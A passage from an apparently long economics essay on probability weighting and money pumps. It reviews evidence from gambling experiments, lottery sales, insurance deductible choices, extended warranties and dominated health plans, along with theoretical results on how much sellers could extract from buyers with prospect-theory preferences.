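Several other explanations for the plans fit the evidence poorly. Telling people that a clever plan couldn't raise their average winnings made no difference to how many started gambling, which suggests that they weren't relying on a belief that it could. When Heimer and colleagues converted the typical plan and the typical behaviour into a single gamble each, most people who were willing to gamble chose the one that matched the plan, which suggests that they wanted its small chance of a large win. A wish to break even could explain why people chase losses, but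 not why they plan to stop after them. Salience theory may be a stronger rival explanation, and other researchers have used it to study similar departures from plans.

#### How much people foresee, and what it costs them

Some people seem to know that they won't keep to their plans. When the limits were binding, 95% of people started betting, compared with 82% of those who would have to decide as they went along. The difference suggests that some people value commitment, whereas Hey and Paradiso's students bid less for it.

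But people also trusted limits they could override too much. In a separate experiment with 149 people, those who could override their limits were about as likely to start betting as those who couldn't. Of those who reached a limit they could override, 81% kept betting. This is the best evidence that people fail to foresee that they will change their plans, because the same people made the plans and then broke them.

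The bets were fair, so people lost no money on average by breaking their plans. Heimer and colleagues instead estimated the loss according to the preferences people had at the start. In simulations based on Tversky and Kahneman's theory, a naive gambler's loss was worth up to twice the amount of a single bet, or $1 in this experiment. A sophisticated gambler would pay up to 83 cents for binding limits. These estimates assume that people's first plans reflect what they really want. In support of this, Heimer and colleagues found that when asked about their total winnings and losses instead of the next bet, people who had already won or lost a bet still favoured stopping earlier after losses.

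Neither the gamblers nor the currency traders suffered a sure loss. Someone who chases her losses sometimes wins them back, and no one sold these people a gamble and then charged them to undo it. But a broker could profit from their naivety without a money pump by offering limits that customers can override, because some will then take risks they would otherwise have avoided. Active retail traders lose money on average in the currency market Heimer and colleagues studied, so those customers would be taking the extra risks on unfavourable terms. Unlike the trader with the card and the wheel, the broker wouldn't need to know anyone's preferences or make a second offer.

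## How much sellers could extract in theory

A broker can profit from a single trade if a customer will pay more for a risk than it is worth on average. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2012) proved in *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences* that there is no limit to the average profit a seller can make from a buyer who follows prospect theory. Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved in *Safety in Markets* that in a competitive market, consumers whose tastes change over time never trade their way to a sure loss. These results are compatible because the first is about unfavourable prices and the second is about money pumps.

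### A tiny chance of a huge prize

Suppose a ticket costs L and pays G with a very small probability p. On Tversky and Kahneman's fitted curves, the buyer compares a gain of G − L, weighted by w(p), with a loss of L that is almost certain and counts 2.25 times as heavily as a gain. She buys if

w(p) × (G − L)^0.88 ≥ 2.25 × L^0.88

so the smallest prize that will tempt her is about

G = L × (2.25 / w(p))^(1/0.88).

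For a one-in-a-million chance, the curve gives a weight of about 0.00022, more than 200 times the true probability. Dividing 2.25 by that weight gives about 10,300, and raising the result to the power 1/0.88 gives about 36,000. She will therefore pay $1 for a one-in-a-million chance of about $36,000, which costs the seller less than four cents on average and leaves a profit of about 96 cents.

| Chance of winning | Smallest prize that sells a $1 ticket | Average payout |
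|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $64 | 64 cents |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,500 | 15 cents |
| 1 in a million | $36,000 | 3.6 cents |
| 1 in a billion | $4.4 million | 0.4 cents |

The seller can also raise the price. On these curves, a ticket that costs 1,000 times as much needs a prize 1,000 times as large, so the buyer will also pay $1,000 for a one-in-a-million chance of $36 million. The seller then makes about $964 per ticket on average, and the formula sets no upper limit on the price.

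The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Suppose the buyer values a gain of x at x^α, and the seller keeps the average payout fixed at c by offering a prize of c/p. The prize is then worth

w(p) × (c/p)^α = c^α × w(p)/p^α

to her. If w(p)/p^α grows without limit as p shrinks, the seller can make the ticket attractive enough to justify any price, however much she dislikes losing. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, w(p) is close to p^0.61 for small chances, and 0.61 is less than 0.88, so the condition holds. It holds for any α on the curve that Prelec proposed, because his weights eventually fall more slowly than any power of p. If she used the stated probabilities, the ratio would be p^(1−α), which shrinks to nothing when α is below 1, and the scheme would fail.

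Competition between sellers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one seller offers the one-in-a-million ticket, and a rival offers a one-in-a-billion chance of $5 million for the same dollar. The buyer prefers the rival's ticket, although its average payout is only half a cent, so the rival wins the customer and makes more money from her. Azevedo and Gottlieb show that a seller can always replace a lottery in this way with one that both buyer and seller prefer, so the standard models of monopoly and competition have no equilibrium.

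None of these buyers has been money-pumped, since one in a million of them wins the prize.

### Buyers who only violate independence

Prospect theory also includes loss aversion and a reference point, so the result might not carry over to people who only have Allais-type preferences. In *Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer*, Liu, Miller and Psomas studied buyers with rank-dependent preferences who value money at face value. For such a buyer, multiplying every payoff in a bet by 1,000 makes the bet 1,000 times as attractive. So if a seller finds one bet that she likes but that loses her money on average, he can scale it up as far as he wants. He can present it as a sale by giving away his goods to anyone who takes the bet.

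However, most people do not value money at face value, and the result changes if extra money matters less to them as they get richer. If a buyer's utility is the logarithm of her wealth, w(p) shrinks faster than the utility of a prize of c/p grows. Longer odds eventually make the ticket less attractive, so the scheme fails even though she still overweights small chances. The same happens if her utility has an upper limit. Unlimited profit therefore requires both probability weighting and a strong enough desire for enormous prizes, and the independence axiom does not restrict the second.

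A buyer with a smaller appetite for large prizes will still take some bets at a loss. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, a 1% chance has a weight of about 5.5%, so a rank-dependent buyer will pay up to about five cents for a 1% chance of $1. An expected-utility maximiser with safe wealth will sell her that chance for slightly more than one cent. *Betting under Common Beliefs* (Beißner, Boonen and Ghossoub, 2026) analyses an economy in which everyone agrees on the probabilities and total wealth is certain. If everyone maximises expected utility and dislikes risk, efficient trade leaves each person with the same income whatever happens. Adding one rank-dependent person can make betting efficient, meaning that nobody can gain by their own standards without someone else losing. With Prelec's weighting function, overweighting small chances more strongly makes people more likely to receive their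 safe payoff, because the bets are confined to rarer events.

Whether such bets harm her depends on whether her decision weights reflect what she really wants. Beißner and colleagues treat the weights as a mistake that a government might correct, at some expense, by teaching statistics.

### Exploitation without lottery tickets

Governments restrict lotteries, so economists have also asked what a seller could do with ordinary sales. Hinnosaar (2016), in *On the impossibility of protecting risk-takers*, designed an auction in which the highest bidder gets the object and pays either nothing or a very large sum, depending on whether the second-highest bid is above a threshold. The losers pay nothing and the seller uses no random draw, but each bidder faces a gamble because she doesn't know the other bids.

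The auction exploits people who care less and less about each extra dollar of a large loss. Someone who would go bankrupt after losing $100,000, for example, may not care whether she owes $1 million or $2 million. The seller can then double the payment while hardly reducing the chance that she has to make it. Hinnosaar proved that sellers can earn unlimited profits with such auctions if, and only if, buyers view very large losses this way. He extends the result to people who weight probabilities, but his main result is for expected-utility maximisers, so vulnerability to this auction is not evidence of Allais-type preferences. He knows of no seller who uses the auction, but argues that this doesn't show it would be unprofitable.

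Liu and colleagues found that some restrictions on what a seller can offer protect buyers, such as a rule that lets him charge a fixed price for a chance of getting his goods but not add cash prizes. In three of the four classes of restricted sale they studied, a seller who sets a fixed price for each item, or one price for the whole bundle, earns at least a constant fraction of what he could earn by tailoring his offers to the buyer's probability weights. The buyer faces no risk at those fixed prices, so her weights don't affect whether she buys.

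*Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) studies buyers who are vulnerable for a different reason. They decide whether to buy a lottery by asking one earlier buyer how it went. Suppose a lottery gives 90% of buyers a gain of $1 and costs the other 10% $100 each. Nine in ten people who ask an earlier buyer will hear good news and buy, although they lose $9.10 on average. The paper shows that a market can also exploit such people through speculation in a worthless asset. But their mistake is about the odds, and someone with Allais-type preferences who knew the odds would not necessarily make it.

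### How competition can stop a money pump

In his lecture slides *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) imagines someone who believes that eating an apple will save her life and values one at $10 million. Her mistake costs her nothing, because competing farmers sell her apples at the usual price. If she believes that only one farmer's apples will save her, and he knows it, he can charge her a fortune.

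The same reasoning applies to money pumps. Laibson gives the example of a consumer who has three units of food for today, two for tomorrow and one for the day after. She always gives the present twice as much weight as any later day. Today, she cares equally about the two later days and would like to split their food evenly. Tomorrow, she will want to eat more that day, but she doesn't foresee this. The table shows how each trade changes her food for the three days.

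| | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After today's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After tomorrow's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A single trader takes a little food from her in each trade, so she ends up with less on every day. If traders compete, they undercut each other until they swap food for food of equal value, and her two trades return her to where she started. In general, if she can trade only at fixed market prices and throws nothing away, the total value of what she holds and has eaten can't fall, so she can't end up with less on every day.

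*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) sets out the assumptions behind the theorem. There is no uncertainty, and everyone knows current and future prices, which don't change. People always want more, but each extra unit adds less to their utility. Their preferences are also *time-separable*, meaning the utility they get from eating on one day doesn't depend on how much they eat on other days.

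The last assumption rules out cases where people give up wealth to control their later selves. Laibson and Yariv constructed a counterexample in which a consumer initially cares only about the final day. She knows that the more wealth she has tomorrow, the less she will save, because her preferences are not time-separable. She does best by giving some of her wealth away, and so suffers a sure loss even at competitive prices.

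In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that when trading is costly, people are likely to suffer a sure loss only if they have false beliefs about their own future behaviour. In the food example, a consumer who makes both trades ends up with her original food but has paid two commissions. She would not have made the first trade if she had foreseen the second.

### Whether this protects people with Allais-type preferences

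The theorem does not cover people and firms with Allais-type preferences. It involves no risk, and it assumes time-separability, which corresponds to the axiom they violate. If we replace days with the possible outcomes of a lottery, separability means that the value of money in one outcome doesn't depend on what the person would have received in another.

But competitive prices still help the naive woman with the card and the wheel. Her ticket gives her a 25% chance of $3,000, worth $750 on average. If competing traders sell every gamble at its average payout, she can swap it for a 20% chance of $3,750, which she prefers according to the fitted curves. If the heart comes up, she then has an 80% chance of $3,750, which she sells for $3,000. Her first ticket would have paid the same amount, so she has changed her mind, as the trader hoped, without paying a fee.

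Competition would also stop the pump aimed at sophisticated choosers from working. In that pump, the woman pays the trader $20 to promise not to offer her $3,000 later. His promise is worthless to her if his rivals can make the same offer.

These arguments require several traders to quote prices for a half-played lottery, and the woman to know those prices. A swindler dealing with an isolated customer faces no such competition. But where competition works, Laibson and Yariv point out that the absence of sure losses doesn't show whether people have standard preferences. Economists therefore can't conclude from the rarity of money pumps that Allais-type preferences are rare.

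Even where competition prevents sure losses, it doesn't prevent all harm. If Laibson's consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units of food, free trade at fair prices leaves her with 3, 2 and 1. By her preferences on each of the three days, she would have been better off not trading. Competition can also be slow to lower prices when buyers misjudge products. If their errors follow a bell curve, going from 10 sellers to 1,000 cuts the mark-up by only about half.

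Sellers may also have no reason to correct their customers. Laibson describes a bank that offers cheap accounts and makes its money from hidden fees. A rival with transparent prices could explain the fees to the bank's customers, but customers who understood the fees would do better to keep the cheap account and avoid them. Sellers of overpriced risks could face the same problem, because a customer who learns the true odds may stop buying from anyone.

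### Measuring money pumps in grocery purchases

Economists have also estimated how much a trader could extract from real shoppers. Echenique, Lee and Shum used supermarket scanner data to calculate a "money pump index" in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011).

Suppose a shopper buys four pizzas and two tubs of ice cream in a month when pizzas cost $3 and tubs $2. The next month the prices are reversed, and she buys two pizzas and four tubs. She spends $16 each month. But each month she could have bought the other month's basket for $14, so her choices seem to show that she prefers each basket to the other. A trader who bought each basket when it cost $14 and sold it to her when it cost $16 would make $4. The index is this profit as a share of her spending, here $4 out of $32, or 12.5%. As *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) points out, she could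 have saved the same $4 herself by buying each basket in the other month.

Echenique and colleagues calculated the index for 494 households in a city in the American Midwest, using their food purchases from 1991 to 1993. They found inconsistent purchases in 396 households. The index averaged about 6%, or $12.80 for a household that spent the average $213 a month on food. It was higher for older, poorer and less educated households. The 6% is an average over separate inconsistencies, so it does not mean that a trader could take 6% of everything these households spent on food.

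The inconsistencies may be the result of errors in the price data. The researchers knew the shelf prices but not every discount, and a wrong price can make a consistent shopper look inconsistent. When they assumed errors about as large as the variation in coupon discounts, none of the inconsistencies was large enough to rule out rational behaviour. Their test was biased towards finding shoppers rational, but even with assumed errors a fifth as large, it rejected rational behaviour in only about 5% of cases.

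In a comment on the paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013) showed that the average and median index are too hard to compute in large datasets. With 26 four-week periods, a household's purchases could form more than 10²⁵ loops, so the original researchers had checked only loops of up to four purchases. Cherchye and colleagues proposed using the largest and smallest values instead, which a computer can find quickly, and applied them to the same households.

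The index measures how much a trader could have taken from each household if he had known its purchases in advance, and Echenique and colleagues call this trader "a fictional character". The index also has nothing to do with risk. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two years of supermarket purchases by 1,055 shoppers in southern China with 22 investment decisions the same people made in an experiment. People who shopped more consistently did not invest more consistently, on the money pump index or any of three other measures. A trader who found an exploitable shopper in the scanner data would therefore have no reason to expect that he could exploit her with lotteries.

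### Why nobody extracts unlimited profits

The first limit on what a seller can extract is how much money buyers have or can borrow. Hinnosaar notes that when bidders have finite budgets, his auction's profits depend mainly on how much money they have and hardly on how much they value the object.

A second limit is the size of the prize a seller can credibly promise. To sell a $1,000 ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning, he would have to promise over $4 billion. If the largest prize he can credibly promise is $1 million, the fitted curves no longer imply unlimited profit. The best simple ticket he can offer then has about a one-in-90 chance of winning, costs about $16,700 and earns him about $5,600 on average. Even that profit is probably too optimistic, since few people are likely to pay $16,700 for such a ticket.

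Gambling laws also stop most firms from selling tickets like these. American regulators treat a promotion as gambling if it combines a prize, chance and a payment to take part. Hinnosaar's auction avoids this definition, but the seller would still need bidders willing to risk ruin.

A limit on prizes also lets competition lower profits, as it usually does. In Azevedo and Gottlieb's model, a rival can always attract customers and increase his profit by offering a larger prize at longer odds. Once every seller offers the largest prize buyers will believe in, a rival can win customers only by cutting his price or improving the odds, and both reduce his profit.

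## Insurance markets

Gambling laws stop most firms from selling long-odds tickets, but insurers legally sell something similar. Someone who insures against a rare loss pays a small sum for a small chance of a large payment, so people who overweight small chances should be willing to overpay for the policy. Insurance customers also already own a risk, which is one of the conditions for a money pump. Many pay prices that ordinary risk aversion can't explain, but it is harder to show that Allais-type preferences are the reason.

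### What people pay for a lower deductible

Much of the evidence concerns deductibles, the part of each claim that customers pay themselves. A lower deductible costs more, and its only benefit is a smaller bill if the customer makes a claim. Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, found that most home insurance customers paid much more for a low deductible than it would save them on average.

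*The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) gives prices and claim rates for 4,170 households that bought car and home insurance from a large American insurer in 2005 or 2006. The average savings below are calculated as if every claim were larger than the deductible.

| | Home | Car, collision | Car, other damage and theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a claim in a year | 8.4% | 6.9% | 2.1% |
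| Price of cutting the deductible from $1,000 to $500 | $74 | $41 | $23 |
| Average saving from that cut | $42 | $35 | $11 |
| Price of cutting it from $500 to $250 | $56 | $54 | $30 |
| Average saving from that cut | $21 | $17 | $5 |
| Households that chose $250 or less | 31% | 26% | 53% |

More than four in five households chose a home deductible of $500 or less. At the average price, they paid an extra $74 a year to save $42 on average. The households that went down to $250 paid another $56 to save an average of $21. These prices are unfavourable, but the choices are not dominated and are not money pumps, because a household that makes a claim comes out ahead.

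An expected-utility maximiser would need an absurd dislike of risk to pay this much. Suppose her utility is −e^(−rx), where x is her wealth and r measures her risk aversion, which in this formula is the same at every level of wealth. She will pay $56 to cut her home deductible from $500 to $250 only if

0.916 + 0.084e^(500r) ≥ e^(56r) × (0.916 + 0.084e^(250r))

which requires r to be at least about 0.003. But someone with that r will turn down any coin flip that could lose her ln 2 / r, or about $230, however much she could win. She would refuse to risk $230 for an even chance of a billion dollars.

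Sydnor's own calculations gave similarly strange results, with relative risk aversion in the triple digits. Logarithmic utility has a relative risk aversion of 1, and Bushong (2025), in the lecture slides *Behavioral Economics*, puts the highest believable value at 5. Choosing a different utility formula would not solve the problem. Bushong cites a proof by the economist Matthew Rabin that any risk-averse expected-utility maximiser who would always refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110 must also refuse one between losing $1,000 and winning any sum.

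### Separating probability weights from risk aversion

Barseghyan and colleagues wanted to know whether customers overpay because they dislike large losses or because they act as though claims were more likely than they are. One choice between two deductibles isn't enough to tell. For example, a household with a 5% chance of a claim might be willing to pay up to $50 to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500 because it values every dollar equally but acts as if the chance were 10%. Or it might use the true 5% and be quite risk averse, with an r of 0.00222.

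A third deductible can distinguish the two explanations. If the household only overweights the chance of a loss, each dollar of cover is worth the same to it, so it will pay $25 for a further cut to $250, which is half as large as the first cut. If it is risk averse, the first cut is worth more than twice as much as the second, because it removes the most painful part of the loss, and it will pay only $18.61 for the second. Prices and claim rates vary between households for reasons largely unrelated to their attitudes to risk, such as how well the local fire service protects them. Barseghyan and colleagues could therefore estimate both the decision weights and the risk aversion.

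The table shows their main estimates and what they imply for a cut from $1,000 to $500.

| Chance of a claim | Decision weight | Average saving | Would pay, risk aversion only | Would pay, weights only | Would pay, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.3% | $10 | $14 | $42 | $57 |
| 5% | 11.1% | $25 | $35 | $56 | $75 |
| 7.5% | 13.5% | $38 | $52 | $67 | $90 |
| 10% | 15.6% | $50 | $68 | $78 | $104 |

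At most of these claim rates, the weights add more to what households will pay than risk aversion does. Without the weights, Barseghyan and colleagues estimated r at 0.0129, twenty times their estimate with the weights. By the same calculation as before, a person with that r would refuse any coin flip that could lose her $54.

The weights look much like those from laboratory experiments. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve for gains, a 2% chance gets a weight of about 8%, and a 10% chance gets about 19%. The insurance weights rise more slowly and seem to approach 6% or 7%, rather than zero, as the chance of a claim nears zero, although few households in the data had a chance below 1%.

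Loss aversion alone can't explain these choices. In its original form, it treats losses as worse than gains, but every outcome of buying insurance is a loss. A later version by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin compares each outcome with what the person expected. With a chance μ of a claim and loss aversion of strength Λ, a household acts as if the chance were

μ + Λμ(1 − μ).

Λ has to be about 3.2 to match the estimated weight at 2% but about 0.6 to match it at 10%, and the same households can't have both values. The economist Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion fails in the same way. Either theory might still play a part alongside probability weighting.

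Inertia is also an unlikely explanation. Barseghyan and colleagues used only each household's first choice of deductible, so nobody in the data was renewing an old policy.

Not everyone had such weights. When Barseghyan and colleagues let the weights differ between households, the middle 95% ranged from about a quarter to 2.7 times the average, so some households treated a 2% chance as roughly 2%. Choices were also so noisy that, in simulations, random errors of the estimated size changed a household's chosen deductible about half the time. Barseghyan and colleagues also mention a 1994 field study by Charles Cicchetti and Jeffrey Dubin that found little probability weighting in purchases of insurance for telephone wiring.

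### Weights or wrong beliefs

A more serious limitation of the estimates, which Barseghyan and colleagues acknowledge, is that they don't distinguish probability weighting from mistaken beliefs. A household that knows its chance of a claim is 5% but weights it as 11% will choose the same deductible as one that believes the chance is 11%. The first household has Allais-type preferences, while the second may be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with bad information. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues point out in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* that people with expected-utility preferences can differ in their beliefs as well as in the curvature of their utility functions.

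Whether a customer overpays because of wrong beliefs or Allais-type preferences makes little difference to the insurer's profits. But learning the true odds should stop only the customer with wrong beliefs from overpaying, because the one with Allais-type preferences already knows them.

Extended warranties come close to this test. They pay for repairs after the manufacturer's cover ends. According to slides by the economist Jose Miguel Abito, one in four television buyers at the American retailer in his data also bought a warranty. The warranty cost more than 22% of the television's price, but fewer than 7% of televisions failed. The buyer of a $500 set therefore paid at least $110 for cover worth less than $35 on average, even if every repair cost as much as a new television.

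Abito and Salant (2019) applied Barseghyan and colleagues' model to this market. They concluded that people buy warranties mainly because they distort the chance of failure, and that ordinary risk aversion and sellers' market power matter less. An earlier version of their paper, *The Effect of Product Misperception on Economic Outcomes*, estimated that without the distortion, sales and profits would each fall by more than 80%.

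They also found in an experiment that people would pay significantly less for a warranty after learning how often the product fails. Probability weighting can't easily explain this, because telling people a probability they already know should not change how they weight it. At least some of the overpayment must therefore come from not knowing the failure rate. The amount people would still overpay after learning the true rate is a better measure of how much sellers earn from Allais-type preferences, and it is smaller than the total overpayment.

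Huysentruyt and Read's survey of buyers, *How do people value extended warranties?*, suggests a different motive. Consumers greatly overestimated both how often products break and how much repairs cost, but these errors don't fully explain why they bought warranties. Their decisions depended on how bad a breakdown would be, not on how likely it was. The best predictor of buying was the "peace of mind" they expected from a warranty.

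If people ignore the odds, their behaviour looks like an extreme form of probability weighting in which every small chance has the same weight. The deductible choices don't fit this pattern, because customers responded to differences in claim rates almost as strongly as they should have. Paying for peace of mind is harder to classify as harm. Someone who pays $110 to stop worrying about her television gets something for her money whether or not it breaks. An expected-utility maximiser could do the same if her outcomes include how she feels as well as how much money she has.

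### Cover that no attitude to risk explains

Some insurance purchases are too expensive even for people who weight probabilities. Collier and Ragin (2018) studied nearly 180,000 flood insurance policies and found that many households insured their homes for more than it would cost to rebuild them. Damage exceeded the estimated cost of rebuilding only 40 times, by an average of $6,872, so the extra cover was worth an average of $1.53 per household, but buyers paid an average of $71.07 for it.

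Under expected utility, a buyer would need a relative risk aversion of about 117 to justify this purchase. Tversky and Kahneman's probability weighting curve for gains doesn't justify it either. It gives a 0.02% chance a weight of about 0.55%, so a buyer who values money linearly would pay at most $38.

The share of customers who overinsured also varied between sellers, from about 15% at one insurer to more than 30% at another. This suggests that sellers' recommendations matter more than customers' views about risk. The extra cover is unfavourably priced, but it occasionally pays out, so buying it is close to a dominated choice without strictly being one.

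Employees who choose their own health insurance often pick a plan that costs them more than another available plan, however much care they use. Suppose two plans cover the same doctors and treatments, but one has a $500 deductible and the other a $1,500 deductible. If the first plan's premiums are $1,200 a year higher, its members pay $1,200 more overall in a healthy year and $200 more in a year when they are very sick.

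*Choose to Lose* (Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor, 2017) examines the health plan choices of 23,894 employees at an American firm. The firm offered a large menu of plans that differed only in premiums and in how much of their medical bills employees had to pay themselves. Nearly every plan with a low deductible was dominated by a similar plan with a higher one. A majority of employees chose a dominated plan, and their extra costs were about 24% of their chosen plans' premiums.

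No degree of risk aversion or belief about one's health can justify paying more in every case. Rank-dependent utility can't justify it either, because it never selects a plainly inferior option in a single choice. The three researchers then gave people hypothetical choices to find out what had gone wrong. Most of the problem was that people didn't understand how health insurance works. The length of the menu was not the main problem, since people made similar choices from much shorter ones. They also didn't have an informed wish to avoid high deductibles.

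Dominated plans are common, and they can arise without anyone designing them to exploit careless buyers. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, looked at firms that offered both a high-deductible and a low-deductible plan. At roughly half of these firms, the high-deductible plan was better across a wide range of expected medical needs, typically by more than $500 a year.

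A low-deductible plan can be a dominated choice when employers pass on differences in average cost. Low-deductible plans cost more per member, partly because they attract sicker people, who expect large medical bills. If the employer charges members for the whole difference, the extra premium can easily exceed the most that the lower deductible could save them. Employees who choose such a plan lose money, but no one is exploiting them, and nothing suggests that their attitude to risk is unusual.

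Recent research also points to confusion and inattention. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) examines employees at a large public university and connects their choice of dominated health plans with their failure to collect employer matching contributions to their retirement savings. Attitudes to risk are unlikely to explain both, since turning down a matching contribution doesn't protect anyone from a loss.

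People also buy too little insurance against disasters. About three-quarters of American homeowners are confident that their policy would fully replace their house, but Cookson, Gallagher and Mulder, in *Coverage Neglect in Homeowners Insurance*, note that disaster survivors have reported for decades that they lacked the cover to rebuild. Collins, in *Insurance*, a teaching text, attributes such gaps mainly to people underestimating the chance of a catastrophe. If probability weighting were the main influence on insurance demand, people should be especially keen to insure against rare, ruinous losses, but many leave part of their house uninsured while paying too much to avoid a $500 bill.

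### Who keeps the money

Warranties are lucrative for the shops that sell them. *Selling extended warranties via independent companies lowers price but hurts consumers* (2015), a summary of research by the marketing scholar Pranav Jindal, reports that retailers typically make 15–20% on appliances and electronics but more than 200% on the warranties. Similarly, in Abito's data, at least two-thirds of the warranty's price was profit, or about twice what the cover cost to provide. Abito also cites analysts' estimate that warranties brought in almost half of the operating income of the American electronics chain Best Buy in 2003.

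But shops compete for customers who will go on to buy warranties by cutting the price of the product. According to Science Codex's *Independent extended warranties*, Jindal expected that if only independent firms could sell warranties, warranties would become cheaper and appliances more expensive, and consumers would on average lose more than they gained. So competition already returns some of the money, though not necessarily to the people who paid it. Someone who buys the discounted television and declines the warranty gains at the expense of someone who accepts it. This arrangement, like that of Laibson's bank with its hidden fees, gives a rival shop little reason to explain the odds. Abito and Salant found that informing consumers would help them more than extra competition would.

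It is less clear that anyone makes an unusual profit in home insurance. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that the median household's expected loss is only 28% of its premium. But that expected loss seems to consist mainly of disaster damage, so the rest of the premium also has to cover ordinary claims and the cost of selling policies and handling claims. *By-Peril Deductible Factors* (Fu and Han, 2010), a presentation from the insurer State Auto, describes home insurance as a line that had lost money in eight of the previous ten years. An insurer can overcharge for low deductibles and still lose money on the policy as a whole, in which case customers with high deductibles may be getting a bargain.

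Regulators also limit how precisely an insurer can exploit its customers. The company that Barseghyan and colleagues studied needed a state commissioner's approval for its pricing formula and could not depart from it. The formula set the price of each deductible as a fixed multiple of a household's base price, plus a small fee. The company could therefore charge more to everyone who wanted a low deductible, but not single out the households with the most distorted weights. Barseghyan and colleagues leave open whether insurers know about these weights or set their prices in response.

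### What an insurance pump would look like

None of this research documents a true money pump. But the probability weights estimated from deductible choices would allow one if customers considered each policy separately, as Barseghyan and colleagues assume.

Suppose a woman faces a 10% chance of a $500 loss, which could come from any of five equally likely causes, only one of which can strike in a year. An insurer sells her a separate policy against each cause. Each policy covers a 2% chance of loss, which she weights at 8.3%, so she will pay $41 per policy, or $205 for all five. The insurer then offers her $80 to give up all five policies together. She weights the whole 10% chance at only 15.6%, which makes the combined cover worth $78 to her, so she accepts. She is now uninsured again and $125 poorer, whether or not the loss occurs.

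The pump fails if she thinks about the five policies together. The first one lowers her total risk only from 10% to 8%, which is worth about $8 to her, so she would refuse to pay $41 for it.

As with the coin-flip ticket, the seller would earn less by completing the pump ($125) than by leaving her insured ($155 on average). A shop that sells a separate warranty with every appliance is already carrying out the profitable part of the pump.

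## Lotteries, betting and lottery-like investments

Like insurance customers, lottery players overpay, but to take on a risk rather than remove one. Simon (2026) of the US Census Bureau reports in *Sales of Lottery Tickets Nearly Doubled and Prizes More Than Doubled* that Americans spent $104.7 billion on state lottery tickets in the 2024 fiscal year and won back $70.2 billion. Players therefore lost an average of 33 cents per dollar, down from 39 cents in 2008. A lottery ticket is still neither a dominated choice nor a money pump, because it sometimes wins.

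### Who loses the money

Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?*, combined sales records with a national survey. According to a 2023 draft of the paper, people in households with incomes under $50,000 spent an average of $17 a month on tickets in 2019, compared with $13 in households with incomes over $100,000. Lotteries paid back 60% of sales that year, so the lower-income group lost an average of about $80 per person over the year and the higher-income group about $60. The true losses are probably larger, because the survey answers add up to $47 billion of spending, while actual sales were $87 billion. If everyone under-reported in the same proportion, the average losses were about $150 and $115.

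Spending varies widely around the average. More than 40% of people reported buying no tickets, while the top tenth accounted for 56% of spending. Each person in the top tenth spent about $1,000 a year and would lose about $400 of it, even before correcting for under-reporting. By comparison, the subjects in Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien's laboratory money pump lost roughly $8 each in the first run.

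### What rollovers reveal about players

Lockwood and colleagues studied which features of a lottery ticket people pay for, using 2,035 draws of Powerball and Mega Millions, the two big multi-state games, between 2010 and 2020. If nobody wins the jackpot, the money rolls over to the next draw. For a given number of tickets sold, chance alone decides whether this happens, so comparing sales after a rollover with sales after a win shows how the jackpot affects demand. Simply comparing jackpots with sales could mislead, because lotteries set the advertised jackpot partly by forecasting ticket sales.

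In California, the second prize rolls over too, because state law bars the lottery from offering fixed prizes. The researchers estimated the effect of price from what happened when Powerball in 2012 and Mega Millions in 2017 raised their ticket prices from $1 to $2. The table shows their estimates as the effect of making a ticket 10 cents better value on average.

| Change worth 10 cents per ticket | Effect on tickets sold |
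|---|---|
| Larger jackpot | +19% |
| Lower price | +5% |
| Larger second prize (California) | +1%, not clearly different from zero |

A risk-averse expected-utility maximiser should respond more to the price than to the jackpot. She is certain to keep the 10 cents from a price cut, but she would receive extra jackpot money only if she won, when the rest of the jackpot would already have made her rich.

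The gap between the two responses can be turned into a decision weight. Suppose a player gives a jackpot with probability π a weight of Φ. To raise its average payout by $1, the lottery has to add 1/π dollars to the prize. If each of those dollars would be worth m′ to her as a winner, compared with a dollar today, the change is worth (Φ/π) × m′ to her. A $1 price cut is worth $1. So

response to jackpot ÷ response to price = (Φ/π) × m′

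Under expected utility, the decision weight Φ equals the probability π, and risk aversion keeps m′, the value of an extra dollar to a jackpot winner, below 1. The ratio Φm′/π should therefore be below 1, but the estimates are about 3.4, or 4.8 after allowing for a 30% tax on winnings. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth only a little over two cents to someone who has just won a typical jackpot, so Φ has to be about 221 times π to match the after-tax estimate. Players then act as if a one-in-292-million chance were one in 1.3 million.

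The usual probability weighting curves don't fit this evidence, even though it looks like strong evidence of probability weighting. Lockwood and colleagues show that under those curves, including Tversky and Kahneman's, sales should respond more to the second prize than to the jackpot, because people overweight both chances and winning a smaller prize reduces the value of an extra dollar by less. A straight line with a jump at zero does fit. Players give any chance of the jackpot a small fixed bonus, and beyond that they count probabilities at about a third of their true size.

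Players may also ignore the second prize because they don't know how big it is. Lotteries put the jackpot on billboards, but players in California have to work out the next second prize from the results of the last draw.

Players also don't seem to notice the odds. Mega Millions in 2013 and Powerball in 2015 made their jackpots much harder to win without changing the ticket price. Sales afterwards followed the size of the jackpot, with no sign that the longer odds deterred buyers. These players may be ignoring the odds rather than weighting them.

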